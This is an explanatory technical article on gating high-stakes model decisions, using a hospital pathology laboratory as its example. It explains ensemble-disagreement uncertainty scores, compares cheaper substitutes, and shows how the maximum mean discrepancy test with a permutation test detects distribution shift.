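# Gating high-stakes machine-learning decisions with ensemble disagreement and distribution-shift tests

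## What the gate decides

A learned model is a program that takes its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. It can be very accurate on new cases that resemble those examples and badly wrong on others. It returns an answer either way, and the wrong answers may look no different from the right ones. Where a wrong answer does serious harm, engineers can put a gate between the model and the action. The gate is a rule that determines, for each case, whether the model's action goes ahead or a fallback policy takes over. The fallback policy is more conservative, such as a simple controller, a safe stop or a human decision. Handing a case to the fallback policy is called a deferral.

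A gate has to rely on something measurable before anyone knows the outcome. One candidate is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different random starts. Engineers compute how far the models' outputs differ on the current input. The other candidate is a test of whether recent inputs still resemble the training data. A common choice for this test is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of samples.

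The running example is a hospital laboratory with invented numbers. Pathologists look for tumours in thin slices of tissue on glass slides. The laboratory scans the slides, and a model sorts the images. If the model clears a slide, the laboratory reports "no tumour" and no pathologist reads it. A pathologist reads every slide that the model flags as a possible tumour, so only the proposals to clear need a gate. The fallback policy is to have a pathologist read the slide. In an ordinary week 1,100 slides arrive, and 100 of them contain a tumour. The model flags 90 of those along with 10 clean slides, and it proposes to clear the remaining 1,000, including the 10 tumour slides it missed.

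Suppose the gate lets 800 of the 1,000 clearances through and defers 200. Its coverage, the share of cases in which the model's action goes ahead, is 80 per cent. Suppose also that eight of the ten wrong clearances are among the 200 deferred slides. The other two are missed errors, wrong actions that the gate lets through. The executed error, the error rate among the cases that the gate lets through, is 2 in 800, or 0.25 per cent, compared with 1 per cent without the gate. The remaining 192 deferred slides are false alarms, which a pathologist reads although the model was right about them.

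In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026), a robot has an uncertainty score u(x) for the input x and a threshold τ. It acts if u(x) ≤ τ and defers otherwise. Lowering τ reduces coverage. It also reduces the executed error if the score tends to be higher for wrong actions than for right ones. Under the test in *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a signal is useful if accuracy among the executed cases rises as coverage falls. A score unrelated to error fails that test. If the laboratory deferred 200 clearances at random, it would catch about two of the ten errors, and the executed error would stay at about 8 in 800, or 1 per cent.

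Another option is never to trust the model. Some safety filters in robotics, for example, continually align the learned controller's output with a backup policy that uses no learned model. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on robot control, calls this much too conservative for tasks that need learned perception. It argues that learned components are generally reliable and that the fallback is there for rare failures. Similarly, in the laboratory, a model that clears slides is pointless if a pathologist rereads every slide it clears. A gate can also use evidence other than disagreement and shift. Paudel (2022), in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*, describes a system by Gurău and colleagues that records how well a robot detected pedestrians at each place it visited. When the robot returns, the system either lets it drive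 itself or has a human take over, depending on that record and on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule for the reject option in pattern recognition, which is to withhold a classification whenever the probability of the most likely class falls below a fixed threshold. The rule assumes exact probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that it is no longer optimal when they contain estimation errors, as the outputs of trained models do.

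### Distribution shift

Training data come from a distribution, which determines how often each kind of input x occurs and which correct answers y go with it. A distribution shift is a difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data the model receives in use. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error. The literature distinguishes several kinds of shift, and three matter for a gate because its signals react to them very differently.

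In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, a laboratory's new scanner might make the same tissue look bluer without changing whether it contains a tumour. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) lists scanners, staining protocols and sample preparation among the causes, and advises anyone working on a practical pathology problem to expect this kind of shift.

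In a label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change, but the slides within each class look the same as before, so p(x | y) is constant. Suppose a cancer clinic begins to send its slides to the laboratory, and 300 of the weekly 1,100 now contain a tumour instead of 100. The model still misses one tumour in ten and flags one clean slide in a hundred, so it proposes 822 clearances, of which 30 are wrong. The error rate among its proposals has risen from 1 to 3.6 per cent, although none of the slides is unusual. Jahanifar and colleagues describe a shift from common to rare, in which a detector of dividing cells, trained on image tiles full of them, may perform poorly on whole slides where such cells are scarce.

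In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in the definition of a label as new knowledge becomes available. In the laboratory, a new guideline might reclassify some borderline growths from harmless to tumours. Their slides would look the same as before, so the model would keep clearing them.

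The gate cannot detect a pure concept shift. The distribution of inputs stays the same, so comparing inputs reveals no change, and the ensemble members produce the same outputs on the same images as before. Only fresh labels would expose the problem, for instance if a pathologist reread a sample of the cleared slides. Real shifts are seldom this pure, and Jahanifar and colleagues warn that the division of shifts into kinds is a theoretical abstraction that may not hold in practice.

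### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model's prediction for a particular slide can also be uncertain when no shift has occurred. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. If the tissue on a slide is too crushed for the image to show which answer is correct, two slides that look alike may have different correct answers, and more training slides will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. For example, the training data may have included only a few examples of a rare tumour, and more of them would reduce the uncertainty. The line between the two kinds depends on how one sets up the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds in classifiers, points out that measuring additional features can reduce the aleatoric part. A pathologist does this by ordering a second stain for the crushed tissue.

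Engineers use disagreement among the models to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Models trained from different random starts should give the same answer if the training data determine it, but may differ otherwise.

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the phrase "more data would reduce it" fails when the data come from the wrong place. In the small example used for the proof, every training input is of one type, and its labels are coin flips. The label of a second type of input equals a hidden bit that has no influence on the first type. A predictor is therefore as uncertain as it can be about the second type, however much data of the first type it is trained on. One labelled example of the second type reveals the bit and removes the uncertainty. Similarly, if the laboratory switches to a stain the model was not trained on, another million slides in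 the old stain may not help, but a few labelled slides in the new one may help a great deal.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critique of uncertainty measures for language-model agents, considers a case in which only two models remain possible and each is certain of the opposite answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement between the models, but close to zero if it shrinks as models are ruled out. A gate can work without settling this dispute because it only needs a number that goes up when the model is likely to be wrong.

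### Why one signal is not enough

Disagreement is available as soon as the ensemble members have processed a slide, and it concerns only that slide. A shift test applies to a window, the batch of most recent inputs, which it compares with a reference sample of stored inputs that represent normal conditions. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton tried such tests on image collections with batches of 10 to 10,000 images, and they state that the method cannot tell whether any given sample is in or out of the distribution.

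The shift test's result therefore comes later. The laboratory receives 220 slides a day, five days a week. If the window holds 220 slides and a new scanner goes into service on Monday morning, the window won't consist entirely of new images until Monday evening. The test may raise an alarm sooner if the change is drastic. If neither the test nor the disagreement measure responds to the new colours, the gate will have cleared about 160 slides from the new scanner by then. A shorter window would fill faster, but a test on fewer slides misses more of the subtle shifts.

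The wait is worth it because some failures can't be detected from any one slide. At the cancer clinic, each slide looks ordinary and the gate still catches eight in ten wrong clearances. But there are now 30 wrong clearances a week instead of ten, so six get through instead of two, and the executed error climbs from 0.25 to about 0.9 per cent. The mix of slides has changed, which only a window can reveal. Conversely, one slide with a very rare tumour hardly moves a statistic computed over 220 slides, but the ensemble may well disagree on it. More generally, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the language of distribution shift suits population averages, such as a model's expected loss, and that individual predictions need a separate notion, which they call functional uncertainty. A model can do badly on a rare input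 even when the training and test distributions are identical.

Their account also suggests that the two time scales protect against different kinds of error. A delivery drone that misses a distant bird in one camera frame has made a sporadic error, which may be tolerable. If engineers trained its vision system on daytime images and the drone flies at night, the errors are consistent and continue until something intervenes.

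The signals also use different information. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish dependent rejectors, which use the predictor's output, from separated rejectors, which assess the input without using the predictor. A dependent rejector can respond to ambiguity, meaning regions where the model cannot recover the right answer. A separated rejector works with any predictor but typically detects only novelty, because it has no access to the predictor's mistakes. Ensemble disagreement is a dependent signal. A shift test on raw inputs has the same limits as a separated rejector, but it evaluates a whole window of inputs at once.

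Neither signal directly measures whether the proposed clearance is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a standard photo-classification set by a factor of two, and the model's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images as unfamiliar would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one, and if it accepted every familiar image, it would let through the model's errors on ordinary data. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) calls a monitor good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is out of distribution. That is the right standard, but, as Rabanser and colleagues note, nobody can directly compute a model's error on new data without labels. They also note that many of the shifts that occur in practice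 are benign.

Uncertainty scores for single inputs fall short in the same way. Gaus and colleagues tested a classifier of first-person video that was wrong on 36.5 per cent of clips. On the tenth of clips where it was most confident, the error rate was 19.9 per cent, which is much lower but still far from safe. Ensembles have a different weakness, because members trained on the same data can agree on the same wrong answer.

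### The five steps

For every slide that the model proposes to clear, the gate goes through the same sequence.

1. **Score the input.** The ensemble members process the image, and the gate computes their disagreement.
2. **Test the window.** The gate compares the latest 220 slides, including those the model flagged, with the reference sample. Between two tests the most recent result stands.
3. **Combine.** A fixed rule turns the two results into one number. A very simple rule puts both on a common scale and takes the larger.
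4. **Compare with a threshold.** The laboratory has set the threshold in advance, in view of what a missed tumour costs and how many slides its pathologists can read.
5. **Act or defer.** If the number is at or below the threshold, the result goes out as "no tumour". If it is above, the slide goes to a pathologist.

The first step produces a new score for each slide, while the result of the second applies to every slide until the next test. A high disagreement score on a harmless slide therefore leads to one unnecessary reading, but under the take-the-larger rule, a false alarm from the window test stops all clearances. If that alarm lasted a week, the pathologists would have 1,000 deferred slides to read instead of 200.

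## Ensemble disagreement on a single input

In the gate's first step, the laboratory runs an ensemble of neural networks on the slide and computes their disagreement. The average of their outputs is the model's answer, so the same networks produce both the recommendation to clear a slide and the evidence for or against it.

### Training the members

A neural network computes its output from the input using a large set of numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on successive batches of examples, which arrive in random order. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) introduced the deep ensemble in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble is a set of networks that have the same architecture and are trained on the same data, but with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial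 weights and the order of the examples.

The runs end with different weights because many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well. For example, if the training data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), every curve of the form y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) fits them exactly, whatever the value of c. At x = 1.5, between the training points, the curves for c = −0.5, 0 and 0.5 give 1.69, 1.5 and 1.31. At x = 4, beyond the training points, they give −8, 4 and 16.

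Training pushes the members of an ensemble towards the same answers on the training slides, so they tend to agree on new slides that closely resemble those. On an unfamiliar slide, each network's output depends on which features it happened to learn. One network may recognise tumours mostly by the shape of the cell nuclei and another mostly by colour, and both work well on the training slides. If a new scanner changes the colours, only the second network is affected and their answers diverge. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) describes each member as a functionally different explanation of the data.

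Ensemble members differ less if they share a starting point. Many engineers start with weights already trained on a large general dataset and only adjust them to the new task. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) did this in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. All ten members of their ensemble for ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, started from the same pretrained weights, so only the randomness of the training steps could make them differ.

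### Scores for classification

Let p_m(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let p̄(k) be the average over all M members. The entropy of a distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k), measures its uncertainty in bits. It is 0 if one class has probability 1, and 1 if two classes have probability 0.5 each. The usual scores are:

- the total uncertainty, H(p̄), which is the entropy of the averaged prediction;
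- the mean entropy of the members, (1/M) Σ H(p_m), an estimate of the aleatoric part;
- the mutual information, which is the total uncertainty minus the mean entropy and serves as an estimate of the epistemic part.

The mutual information is the average number of bits one would gain about the answer by learning which member to believe. It is zero if all members give the same probabilities. The table shows the scores for three slides and an ensemble of five.

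| Slide | Tumour probabilities | Average | Total (bits) | Mean entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 from all five | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.10, 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.550 | 0.421 |
| C | 0.01 from four, 0.96 from one | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.113 | 0.609 |

Slides A and B have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. On slide A, all the members give intermediate probabilities, as they might for an ambiguous image such as one of crushed tissue. On slide B, some members give probabilities near 0 and others near 1, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such a slide. If the model flags every slide with an average of 0.5 or more, a pathologist reads both slides whether or not the members disagree.

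Slide C's average tumour probability of 0.20 leads to a proposal to clear it, although one member gives a probability close to 1. The mutual information is high, so a gate that uses it would probably defer the slide. Mutual information should not be the only score, though, because it would be zero if all five members gave a slide a tumour probability of 0.20. A gate based on it alone would then clear the slide despite an estimated one-in-five chance of a tumour. The total uncertainty would still be high, at 0.722 bits.

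Other scores compare the members in pairs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, D(p‖q) = Σ p(k) log₂ [p(k)/q(k)], is zero if they are equal and grows without limit as q(k) approaches zero for a class with p(k) > 0. Its average over all ordered pairs of members is 0 for slide A, 1.46 bits for slide B and 2.13 bits for slide C. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. It never exceeds one bit, and for an ensemble of two it equals the mutual information.

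The number of pairs grows with the square of the ensemble size. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) proposes a score that takes less computation and uses only the two classes with the highest average probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂. The score is the ratio of the gap p̄₁ − p̄₂ to the sum of the two classes' standard deviations across members, and the model abstains unless this ratio exceeds a chosen k. With k = 1, it abstains on slide B, where the ratio is 0.26, and on slide C, where it is 0.71. On slide A the standard deviations are practically zero and the ratio is enormous, so the rule accepts a prediction that is almost a coin toss. To correct this, the paper also defines the score 1 − (1 − e^(−ratio))·p̄₁, which is 0.40 for slide A, 0.86 for B and 0.59 for C.

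In their tests with five-member deep ensembles, this score ranked images in nearly the same order as mutual information on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes (rank correlation 0.96). The agreement was weaker (0.77) on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because the score ignores disagreement about unlikely classes. Gillis and colleagues consider ignoring it an advantage for decisions. They claim that the score takes less computation, not that it improves detection. This makes little difference for the laboratory, which has only two classes, because comparing five pairs of numbers takes almost no time next to running five networks.

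### Scores for quantities and actions

If the output is a quantity, each member can predict a mean and a variance. Suppose five networks predict a tumour's diameter as 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 mm, each with a variance of 1 mm². The variance of the five means, 2 mm², measures the disagreement. The average of the predicted variances, 1 mm², represents the noise. Malinin and colleagues use the sum, here 3 mm², as the total uncertainty.

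A policy is a model whose output is an action. If it assigns probabilities to a short list of actions, the formulas for classes apply unchanged. If each member outputs a normal distribution over an action such as a steering angle, the Kullback–Leibler divergence can measure how much two members disagree. For members with means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², the divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/(2σ²) nats, so a two-degree gap between the means produces a larger divergence when the variance is smaller.

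Policies can disagree even when the actions they prefer are all safe. Suppose one policy gives a probability of 0.9 to passing an obstacle on the left and 0.1 to passing it on the right, and another has the reverse preference. The mutual information is 0.53 bits even if both routes are safe. But averaging their steering angles could send the robot into the obstacle.

### What disagreement measures

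The Bayesian definition of mutual information averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how plausible the training data make them. Nobody can compute this average for a large network, and an ensemble includes only a handful of settings, found by repeated training. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) argue in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* that uncertainty measures for ensembles typically lack a theoretical justification and that people choose them because they are intuitive or easy to compute.

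Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a partial justification. They start from the bootstrap, which refits a model on many randomly reweighted copies of the training data to measure how much the result depends on the sample. They prove that the mutual information computed from these refitted models approaches the Bayesian value as the training set grows. For two classes, both are approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. For slide B, using the average of 0.60 in place of p gives 0.35 bits, which is not far from the exact 0.42. The formula also implies that the same variance contributes about 25 times as much mutual information at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.5. Small differences between members are therefore informative for clearances, where the average is usually close to zero.

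The bootstrap result varies with both the reweighted data and the random seed, whereas a deep ensemble varies only the seed. To measure what the deep ensemble misses, Jain and Bates trained a full ensemble on each reweighted copy of the data and separated the two contributions. They used two photo collections, a set of news articles and a set of 900 skin-lesion images. The data's contribution was 0.21 to 0.55 times the seed's, and this ratio was highest for the skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble reproduced 83 to 94 per cent of the seed's contribution and ranked the test cases in much the same order (rank correlation 0.87 to 0.96).

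So disagreement captures most of the epistemic uncertainty under these conditions, and somewhat less if the training set is small. The conditions are restrictive because the proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data correctly and that the data could identify it. Jain and Bates concede that both assumptions can appear tenuous for deep networks. Reweighting also cannot add anything that the data lack. If all training slides have the old stain, so do all the reweighted copies, and the analysis does not establish how the members will behave on slides with the new stain.

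### Tests under distribution shift

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared deep ensembles with other methods on shifted data. According to a summary by Gillis and colleagues, the ensembles performed strongly and often did better than approximate Bayesian methods. In 2021, Malinin and colleagues tested ensembles on larger industrial data sets, with mixed results.

One of their tasks was to predict how vehicles around a self-driving car will move over the next five seconds. They trained models on scenes recorded in Moscow without rain or snow, and also tested them on scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. For one type of five-member ensemble, the shift raised the main error measure, a form of negative log-likelihood, from about 58 on the familiar scenes to 95 on the others, but the uncertainty scores did not reflect this change.

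Malinin and colleagues measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted case has a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and all the models they tried fell between 0.49 and 0.53. They suggest that the future of any traffic scene may be so uncertain that it hides the effect of the shift. The scores still had some use for ranking errors. Handing the most uncertain scenes to a human reduced error faster with the same type of ensemble than with a single network, but not with the other type they tried.

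The result was different on their weather task, where ten decision-tree models trained on tropical, dry and mild climates had to predict precipitation in snowy and polar ones. Mutual information separated the shifted cases from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the entropy of the averaged prediction. But entropy was slightly better at finding wrong predictions. Mutual information measures disagreement, which responds more specifically to unfamiliar inputs, but a wrong prediction can also result from noise, which only the entropy includes. Since the gate has to catch wrong clearances, the laboratory should compare both scores on its own past errors. Once the networks have run, the second score takes almost no extra computation.

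Later tests on images have found moderate benefits. Hofman and colleagues report that deep ensembles trained on ImageNet detected clearly different images, such as close-ups of textures, with an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.779 for a single network. When the unfamiliar images resembled the training classes, the ensemble had almost no advantage (0.783 compared with 0.777). The gain on similar images was larger for CIFAR-10 (0.901 compared with 0.872), where each ensemble member began from its own random weights. The ImageNet members shared a starting point, which may explain part of their smaller gain, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

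Hofman and colleagues also improved detection with the same trained networks by using a different formula. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class, then subtracts the smallest entropy of any distribution within those limits from the largest. For slide C, the tumour probability can be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.96, which gives a score of 0.92 bits. Slide B has the same score because a single outlying member is enough to widen the range. The AUROC for clearly different images rose from 0.928 to 0.952 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.820 to 0.828 on ImageNet.

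In medicine, the evidence for separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is weak. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) trained networks on brain scans to outline tumours and predict their grade and two genetic features. Uncertainty scores helped find errors, but splitting them into these two parts did not consistently improve on the total.

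### Size, cost and cheaper substitutes

A larger ensemble is more likely to include a member that disagrees. If one in ten training runs produces a network that recognises a certain rare tumour, the chance of getting at least one such network is 41 per cent with five independent runs, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. Small ensembles also underestimate the mutual information on average, so a threshold set for five members is not valid for ten.

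Each member adds a full training run and a full computation for every input. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train a single model and about 25 hours to train an ensemble. The laboratory, with 220 slides a day, can easily run five networks on each slide. A robot that must choose an action many times a second may lack the time or the hardware to run several networks. Researchers have developed several substitutes that use only one network or have the members share most of one.

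In dropout sampling, engineers train a single network while randomly setting some of its internal values to zero. They keep doing this after training, run the network many times on the same input, and treat the outputs as if they came from different ensemble members. According to a review cited by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, dropout sampling is the most common way to estimate uncertainty in medical imaging, ahead of deep ensembles. It takes less time to train than an ensemble but may not take less time to run. Hofman and colleagues ran the network 100 times per image, compared with ten runs for their ensemble.

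A Bayesian last layer treats only the final layer's weights as uncertain and keeps the earlier layers fixed. The input passes through the earlier layers once, and sampling many versions of the last layer then takes little compute. A shared-backbone ensemble also uses one set of earlier layers, but trains several separate final layers on top of them.

An evidential model estimates uncertainty with a single network instead of an ensemble. For each class it outputs a number α of at least 1, which one can think of as a count of supporting examples. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the total across classes, and the epistemic uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the same total. With two classes, counts of 1 and 1 give a probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 1, while counts of 50 and 50 give the same probability but an uncertainty of 0.02. The network can therefore,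 in principle, distinguish a lack of evidence from evidence that is evenly split between classes.

Hofman and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. In the first, the model may reject some images and is scored on its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. For a gate, this score equals one minus the average executed error over all levels of coverage. The second task is detecting clearly different images, measured by AUROC.

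| Method | Accuracy after rejection, ImageNet | Detection, ImageNet | Detection, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.779 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 0.935 | 0.820 | 0.928 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.921 | 0.780 | 0.894 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.917 | 0.708 | 0.861 |
| Evidential model | 0.907 | 0.743 | 0.890 |
| Shared backbone, 10 final layers | 0.902 | 0.733 | 0.498 |

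The deep ensemble does better than these substitutes in every column, but its lead over a single network on the rejection task is small. It lowers the average executed error from 7.3 to 6.5 per cent, and part of that drop may come from the averaged prediction being more accurate rather than from a better score. In detection, none of the substitutes in the table clearly improves on the plain single network. A single-network method outside the table, which measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the training images, reached 0.935 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the ensemble, but only 0.798 on ImageNet.

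Mosquera Rojas and colleagues compared dropout sampling, deep ensembles and a combination of both on brain scans, and found that no method was consistently best across tasks and measures. A laboratory that already uses dropout sampling therefore has reason to test an ensemble before adopting one.

The poor results of evidential models agree with earlier findings, summarised by Caprio and colleagues, that such models depend heavily on a training setting called the regularisation parameter and underestimate aleatoric uncertainty. As a remedy, Caprio and colleagues train several evidential networks from different seeds and consider all mixtures of their predictions. The system abstains if the total uncertainty is too high and reports which kind of uncertainty is excessive. They claim state-of-the-art detection on small image collections. The type of evidential network they build on came last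 of all methods in the ImageNet detection test of Hofman and colleagues, with an AUROC of 0.564. That test used only one such network, so it does not refute the claim by Caprio and colleagues, but their method has yet to be shown to work on larger images.

### Members that are wrong together

Suppose a slide contains a tumour and all five members give it a probability of 0.01. The mutual information is zero and the total uncertainty is 0.08 bits, so the slide ranks among the safest of the week on both scores. Rescaling the disagreement would not help, because mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty and is therefore always low when the averaged prediction is confident. The two wrong clearances that get past the laboratory's gate each week could well be of this kind.

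Members can share an error because they share their training data. Suppose all the tumour slides in the training set came from one clinic, whose scanner gave them a bluish tint. Every member might then learn to identify tumours by colour, and they would all classify a tumour slide without the tint as healthy. Malinin and colleagues argue that the members of an ensemble rely on different spurious correlations, and that averaging the predictions partly cancels these out. That works if the data contain several spurious correlations of similar strength, but not if one is much easier to learn than the rest.

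Shared internal features can have the same effect. If the shared layers of a network discard a detail, no final layer can respond to it. The shared-backbone ensemble in the table is an extreme case. On CIFAR-10, its disagreement distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones no better than chance, although a single network reached 0.912. The same ensemble did well at rejecting errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, scoring 0.994 compared with the single network's 0.993, so a laboratory that tested its gate only on familiar slides would not notice the problem.

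One response is to train the members to differ. In deep anti-regularised ensembles, the training objective rewards large weights as long as the network still performs well on the training data. Large weights should make the outputs change sharply away from those data, so that the members disagree there. In CIFAR-10 tests by Hofman and colleagues, the method detected clearly different images with an AUROC of 0.914. An ordinary deep ensemble of the same size reached 0.928 and was also better at rejecting errors.

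*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposes adding a network with fixed random weights to each ensemble member. The member's output is f_m(x) = g_m(x) + β·r_m(x), where r_m is the random network, β sets its influence, and g_m is the only part that training adjusts. Suppose the correct output for a training slide is 0, β is 1, and the random networks of two members give 2 and −1. The trainable parts then learn to give −2 and 1. On a slide with a new stain, the random networks may give −1 and 3, and the trainable parts have not been trained to correct for those values. The members therefore tend to disagree on unfamiliar inputs, even if ordinary training would have led them all to the same answer.

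How well this works depends on how strongly the random networks react to the change. A tumour slide without the bluish tint may be so similar to the clean training slides that the corrections learned on those slides still fit. The members would then again agree on the label "clean".

Neither method can detect errors that come from wrong training labels. If the pathologists who labelled the training slides consistently mistook one kind of tumour for harmless tissue, every member will learn to repeat the mistake, and more data of the same kind will make them more confident in it. New slides of that tumour resemble the training slides, so nothing would make the members disagree. The laboratory would discover the error only if someone checked a sample of the cleared slides against better information, such as the patients' later diagnoses.

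## The maximum mean discrepancy test on a window of inputs

In its second step, the gate compares the latest 220 slides with the reference sample, say 1,100 slides from one ordinary week. The two sets always differ somewhat because they come from different patients, so the laboratory needs to measure the difference and know how large it gets when nothing has changed.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) describes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it also reflects differences that leave the averages unchanged. For example, if a faulty lamp makes half of the new slides too dark and the other half too bright, the average brightness may stay the same.

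### From similarity to distance

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two inputs are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)), where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the inputs, each treated as a list of numbers. This kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. The width σ sets how fast the similarity falls with distance. It is 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ.

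The mean embedding of a distribution P is the function μ_P(t) = E[k(x, t)], the average similarity between a point t and inputs drawn from P. It is high where P produces many inputs and low where it produces few. The MMD between P and Q is the distance between their mean embeddings. Its square works out as

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the total is zero.

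The MMD gets its name from an equivalent definition, as the largest amount by which a function's mean under P exceeds its mean under Q, among all functions up to a certain size in the space that the kernel defines. The function that attains this maximum, which Gretton and colleagues call the witness function, is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t). It is negative where recent inputs are more common than reference inputs, so after an alarm the laboratory could look first at the slides with the lowest values.

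With some kernels, the MMD can be zero even when the two distributions differ. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, gives an MMD of zero whenever they have the same mean and variance. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical.

### The estimate and a small example

The laboratory has samples instead of distributions, so it replaces the expected values with averages. For m reference inputs x₁, …, x_m and n recent inputs y₁, …, y_n, the unbiased estimator is

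MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

The first two sums leave out the comparison of each input with itself, which always gives 1 and would inflate the result. This makes the estimator correct on average, but an individual estimate can be negative even though the squared distance it estimates can't be.

In a small example, each input is a single number. The reference points are 0 and 1, the recent points are 2 and 3, and σ is 1, so the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). The similarity is 0.607 at distance 1, 0.135 at distance 2 and 0.011 at distance 3. Each sample contains one pair at distance 1, so the first two terms of the estimate are 0.607 each. The four pairs between the samples have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77.

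### The permutation test

A value of 0.77 means nothing until one knows what values chance produces. The permutation test finds out by shuffling the data.

1. Compute the squared MMD between the reference sample and the window.
2. Pool all the inputs and shuffle them.
3. Treat the first m as a new reference sample and the remaining n as a new window, and compute the squared MMD again.
4. Repeat the shuffle B times, and count how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the original. Call this count c.
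5. Compute the p-value, (c + 1)/(B + 1), and raise an alarm if it is at most 0.05.

If nothing has changed, it makes no difference which inputs are labelled "recent", so the original value is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) point out in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that this holds for any sample size. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the MMD to bacterial gene sequences, gives the p-value in this form. The 1 is added to include the original arrangement.

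The small example has only three distinct ways to split its four points into two pairs.

| Split | Squared MMD |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3} | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The original split has the largest value of the three possible splits, so the p-value is 1/3. It would still be 1/3 if the recent points were 2,000 and 3,000. With three points in each sample, there are ten possible splits, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. An alarm at the 5 per cent level needs at least four points in each sample, which gives 35 splits and a smallest p-value of 0.03.

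A large reference sample removes this limit, because two recent slides and 1,100 reference slides allow more than 600,000 splits. But the test would detect only an extreme change with a window of two slides, since they contain too little information about their distribution.

The permutation test also assumes that the slides are independent. If one patient contributes ten slides that look alike, shuffling scatters them over both groups, so the shuffled values tend to be too small and the test raises too many false alarms. The laboratory can avoid this by entering only one slide per patient into the test.

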